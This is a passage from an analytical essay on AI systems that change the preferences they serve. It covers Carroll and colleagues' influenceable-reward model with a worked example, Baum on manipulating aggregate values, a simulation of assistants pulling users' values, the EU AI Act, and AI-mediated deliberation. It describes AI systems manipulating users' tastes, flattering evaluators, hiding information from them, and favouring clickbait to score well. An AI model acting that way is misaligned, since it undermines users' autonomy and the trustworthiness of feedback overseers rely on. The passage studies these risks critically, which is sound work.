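Nussbaum replies that the political goal should be capability, not actual functioning. A government should make sure that a woman can go to school or own land, but it shouldn't make her do either. This answers much of the objection, because the woman keeps the final choice, but not all of it. Schools cost money, and she might have preferred the government to spend it on a new roof.

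A more modest proposal is to give full weight to what deprived people ask for, but not to treat a small request as a reason to give them little. In the water example, the charity would compare rates of illness instead of hopes. It could also provide the water for a trial period and then ask again, so people could judge from experience without anyone overruling them.

### When a system changes the preference it serves

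An AI system may itself change a person's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Each step has a state of the world, *s*, and a cognitive state, *θ*, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action, *a*, affects the probabilities of both the next state of the world, *s′*, and the person's next cognitive state. Each *θ* has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*), which scores the step as someone in that cognitive state would judge it.

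Ordinary reinforcement learning has only one reward function, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward. In this model, two reward functions can give the same action different scores. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which reward functions to use when comparing policies.

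Suppose Hugo likes novels. His AI assistant can keep recommending them, or it can push celebrity gossip until he prefers gossip to novels. By his present preferences, a month of novels scores 6 and a month of gossip scores 2. By his new preferences, a month of gossip would score 9 and a month of novels 3. The change takes a month, during which he still has his old preferences. The table compares three months of each policy.

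| Preferences used to judge | Keep recommending novels | Switch him to gossip | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: those he starts with | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Novels |
| Current: those he has in each month | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 | Gossip |
| Final: those he ends with | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 | Gossip |
| All: old and new | Old 18, new 9 | Old 6, new 27 | They disagree |

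**Current preferences.** If a system judges each moment by what the person wants at the time, which seems fair, it can gain by replacing preferences that are hard to satisfy with easier ones. Novels would win by 12 to 11 over two months but lose over three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than any average achievable without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. They think recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

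Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Clickbait gets more clicks immediately but damages trust later, so a system optimized only for the next click tends to favor it.

Judging by final preferences gives a system even more reason to interfere, because Hugo's objections during the first month never count. Gossip wins by 9 to 6 even if the assistant plans only one month ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard RLHF, in which evaluators judge a reply after reading it. A chatbot can then score well by flattering the evaluators or hiding information from them.

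**Initial preferences.** Serving Hugo's initial preferences would protect him from the gossip. But if he had started out loving gossip and come to prefer novels on his own, the assistant would try to change him back. This objective can also make a system change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate it once he became one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

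**All preferences.** Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that lets a system act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. If Hugo would read novels without the assistant's help, the rule forbids switching him to gossip. If we replace gossip with playing the piano and keep all the numbers the same, the rule still forbids the switch, though many people would want the assistant to encourage him. The numbers don't include what he is changing to or how the assistant changes him, so no rule that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

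Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one based on the preferences a person would have developed without the system. Every objective either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. For example, the preferences someone would have developed anyway are a poor standard for a therapy chatbot, whose users want help to change in ways they couldn't manage alone.

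### Weighting past and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2019 that someone whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and expected future selves. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero summarise his view in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) and note that a system learning only from a person's history gives no weight to her future selves.

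If Hugo's old and new preferences get equal weight, a month of gossip scores 5.5 and a month of novels 4.5. Novels score higher only if the old preferences get more than 60 percent of the weight. But the Hugo who loves gossip will exist only if the assistant creates him. If his preferences count, the assistant can override the present Hugo's preferences by creating a later Hugo who agrees with it. The assistant could instead count only the selves who would exist without it, but that would also exclude Hugo the pianist.

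The weighted total also assumes that a 9 on Hugo's new scale means more than a 6 on his old one. If his new scores were half as large, novels would win by 3.75 to 3.25. Comparing Hugo before and after the change raises the same problem as comparing two people. His memory of both periods might help, but if he now loves gossip, he may underrate how much he used to enjoy novels.

### Changing the profile instead of the rule

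When a system serves many people, influencing what they want changes the profile itself. Suppose 45 of 100 residents favour x and 55 favour y. If a chatbot persuades six of the 55 to switch, x wins by 51 to 49. Majority rule still meets all of May's conditions, because they concern what the rule does with a profile, not where the profile came from. Nobody has voted dishonestly, so this isn't strategic voting either.

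Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* treated standing, measurement and aggregation as choices for the designer. His *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) considers how people could exploit those choices. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that alters society's aggregate values to suit whoever takes it. A designer might give standing only to allies or ask loaded questions. Outsiders can instead change the population by intimidating voters, forcibly assimilating a minority or even killing their opponents. After such killings, a rule that counts everyone now alive will reflect the survivors' values.

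Baum argues that history has already biased any such count. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations than other populations do, and without genocide they would make up a much larger share of humanity. He also warns that if AI systems had standing, someone could dominate a decision by copying the same software many times.

By Baum's definition, teaching ethics is also manipulation, so he needs a way to tell good manipulation from bad. He suggests asking whether an existing social choice process supports the manipulation, whether it improves standing, measurement or aggregation, and whether it is good according to some independent ethical theory. The campaign for women's suffrage was good because it improved standing. Killing opponents can be hard to condemn on these grounds. If only the living have standing, leaving out the views of the dead is not a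 flaw in standing, measurement or aggregation. A democratically made law against murder would condemn the killing, but a dictatorship may have no such law, which leaves only the independent theory.

As in his argument about standing, Baum concludes that society's aggregate values can't supply the standard, because the manipulation changes those values. This seems right, but it is a weaker reason to give up social choice. Elections also depend on rules against violence and fraud, and those rules don't have to settle the questions on the ballot.

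### A simulation of slow influence

Influence can also be gradual and unintended. Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each have a personal AI assistant. A point in 60-dimensional space represents each person's values, and another point, called the environment, represents the values that would serve her best in current conditions. The environment drifts and sometimes jumps. At each step, her values move a little towards the environment, her neighbours' average and her assistant's model of her, with some random variation. Since that model is a running average of her past values, the assistant pulls her towards the values she used to hold.

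The more strongly the assistant pulled on people, the further they fell behind the environment and the lower their utility was. For one person and a steady drift, Tomašev and colleagues derive a lag of (α + λ)/(λ*w*) steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its model, and *w* is how fast the person learns from the environment. With their default values of 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for *w*, she is 20 steps behind when α is 0, 40 when it is 0.1 and 120 when it is 0.5. In the last case, raising λ to 0.5 would cut the lag from 120 steps to 40.

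After a large, sudden change in the environment, a population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with a pull of 0.5 remained badly adapted. People kept using their assistants anyway, because in the model they stop only when an assistant's picture of their values no longer fits them. Here the picture still fit, although both it and the values were out of date.

Tomašev and colleagues also prove that strong social influence can erase differences between groups. For example, two groups whose best values are +1 and −1 both end up near 0, which suits neither. Building one developer's principles into every assistant also pulls groups together, even when social influence is weak.

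The simulation contains no data about real people, and its main result follows largely from assuming that assistants pull people towards the past. It also assumes that people should keep up with changes in their environment. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the same pull might protect people if society were drifting towards something harmful, such as weaker human rights. They suggest assistants that weaken their pull when users fall behind, but somebody would have to judge which direction counts as forward.

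If real assistants have this effect, a survey would partly measure the assistants' records of what people used to want. A developer who used the survey to train the next assistant would then reinforce those old preferences.

### What European law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies if this leads someone to make a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have made, and if the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

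They would cover a chatbot that tricks people into ruinous investments. They probably wouldn't cover an assistant that slowly gives Hugo a taste for gossip, because it would be hard to identify a harmful decision. They also don't specify whether a developer should count a preference that has changed.

### What makes a change legitimate?

A common criterion for a legitimate preference change is that the person endorses it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant that aims only at her later satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health, leaving her content but eating badly. Her approval would be poor evidence that the change was legitimate, because the assistant produced that approval. If she regretted the change, her regret would be much better evidence that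 something had gone wrong.

A useful test in such cases is whether the influence would still work if the person understood it. A doctor's warning usually would, but flattery often wouldn't. But a gambler can understand how a slot machine keeps him playing and still be unable to stop. People therefore also need the freedom to resist, which means being able to disagree, leave or consult someone else without losing much. A student whose only tutor is a chatbot has less of this freedom than one who can also ask a teacher.

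The person should also have access to reasons. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If accurate evidence changed their minds, there is a stronger case for counting their later beliefs. But true reasons can still mislead. If the careers chatbot gave Ines ten correct facts against medicine and none in its favour, she would be badly informed.

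These criteria concern only how a preference changed. Someone can come to despise her neighbours through free and open argument, so a legitimate change doesn't guarantee that the new preference should count.

Kanwal and Tran propose building similar criteria into AI systems. A system would maximise its estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it must limit conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values.
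- Reflective endorsement: her dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end, must stay below a limit.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that shape her preferences must not grow on average.
- Empowerment: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

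Reflective endorsement fails in Alice's case because her final preferences approve of what the assistant did. Bounded influence would limit how far such an assistant could go, but it measures the size of a change and not its legitimacy. It could therefore rule out a good teacher who greatly changes a student's interests and allow a patient manipulator who stays within the limit. The formula also compares only the average preferences expected under each policy. If a system were equally likely to push someone's politics a long way left or right, the average wouldn't change and the constraint would allow it.

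None of the five constraints requires the system to tell people that it is influencing them. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, measures and baseline open, and acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Their proposal is useful mainly because it requires designers to state these choices, but it doesn't yet give them a way to decide which changes to allow.

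### Deliberation and the Habermas Machine

People deliberate partly to change each other's minds, and good deliberation meets these criteria well. Participants know that others want to persuade them, they hear reasons on several sides, and they can refuse to agree. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* notes that Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both recommend democratic deliberation as a response to adaptive preferences. Deliberation lets people revise their own preferences, so no official has to discount those preferences. But people who are used to being ignored may say little in a meeting.

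DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses an AI as a mediator. In the 2024 experiments, people in small groups in Britain each wrote down an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one by a vote based on those predictions. The members then criticised a draft, and the system revised it. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people, who preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time. Members' views were often closer together afterwards.

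People could criticise drafts, which gave them some freedom to resist. Whether they had access to reasons is harder to assess, because the AI determined how other members' views were presented. People may have moved closer together because they understood each other better, or because the statements were well written. Their preference for the AI's statements doesn't show which explanation is right, since people can vote for a fluent statement that leaves out an awkward argument.

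Later work suggests that a mediator's bias could matter more at scale. Tomašev and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Tsirtsis and colleagues in which AI systems that mediate communication amplify biases across a network. When thousands of groups each have a different human mediator, the mediators' biases may partly cancel out, but if the groups all use the same AI, its bias pushes them in the same direction.

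A developer could check whether mediators influence people's opinions by randomly assigning similar groups to different mediators, both human and AI. If the groups' opinions consistently moved in different directions depending on the mediator, the final votes would partly reflect the mediators' influence. She should also keep a record of people's opinions from before the discussion, and ask for their opinions again some weeks later, when the mediator is no longer there to influence them.
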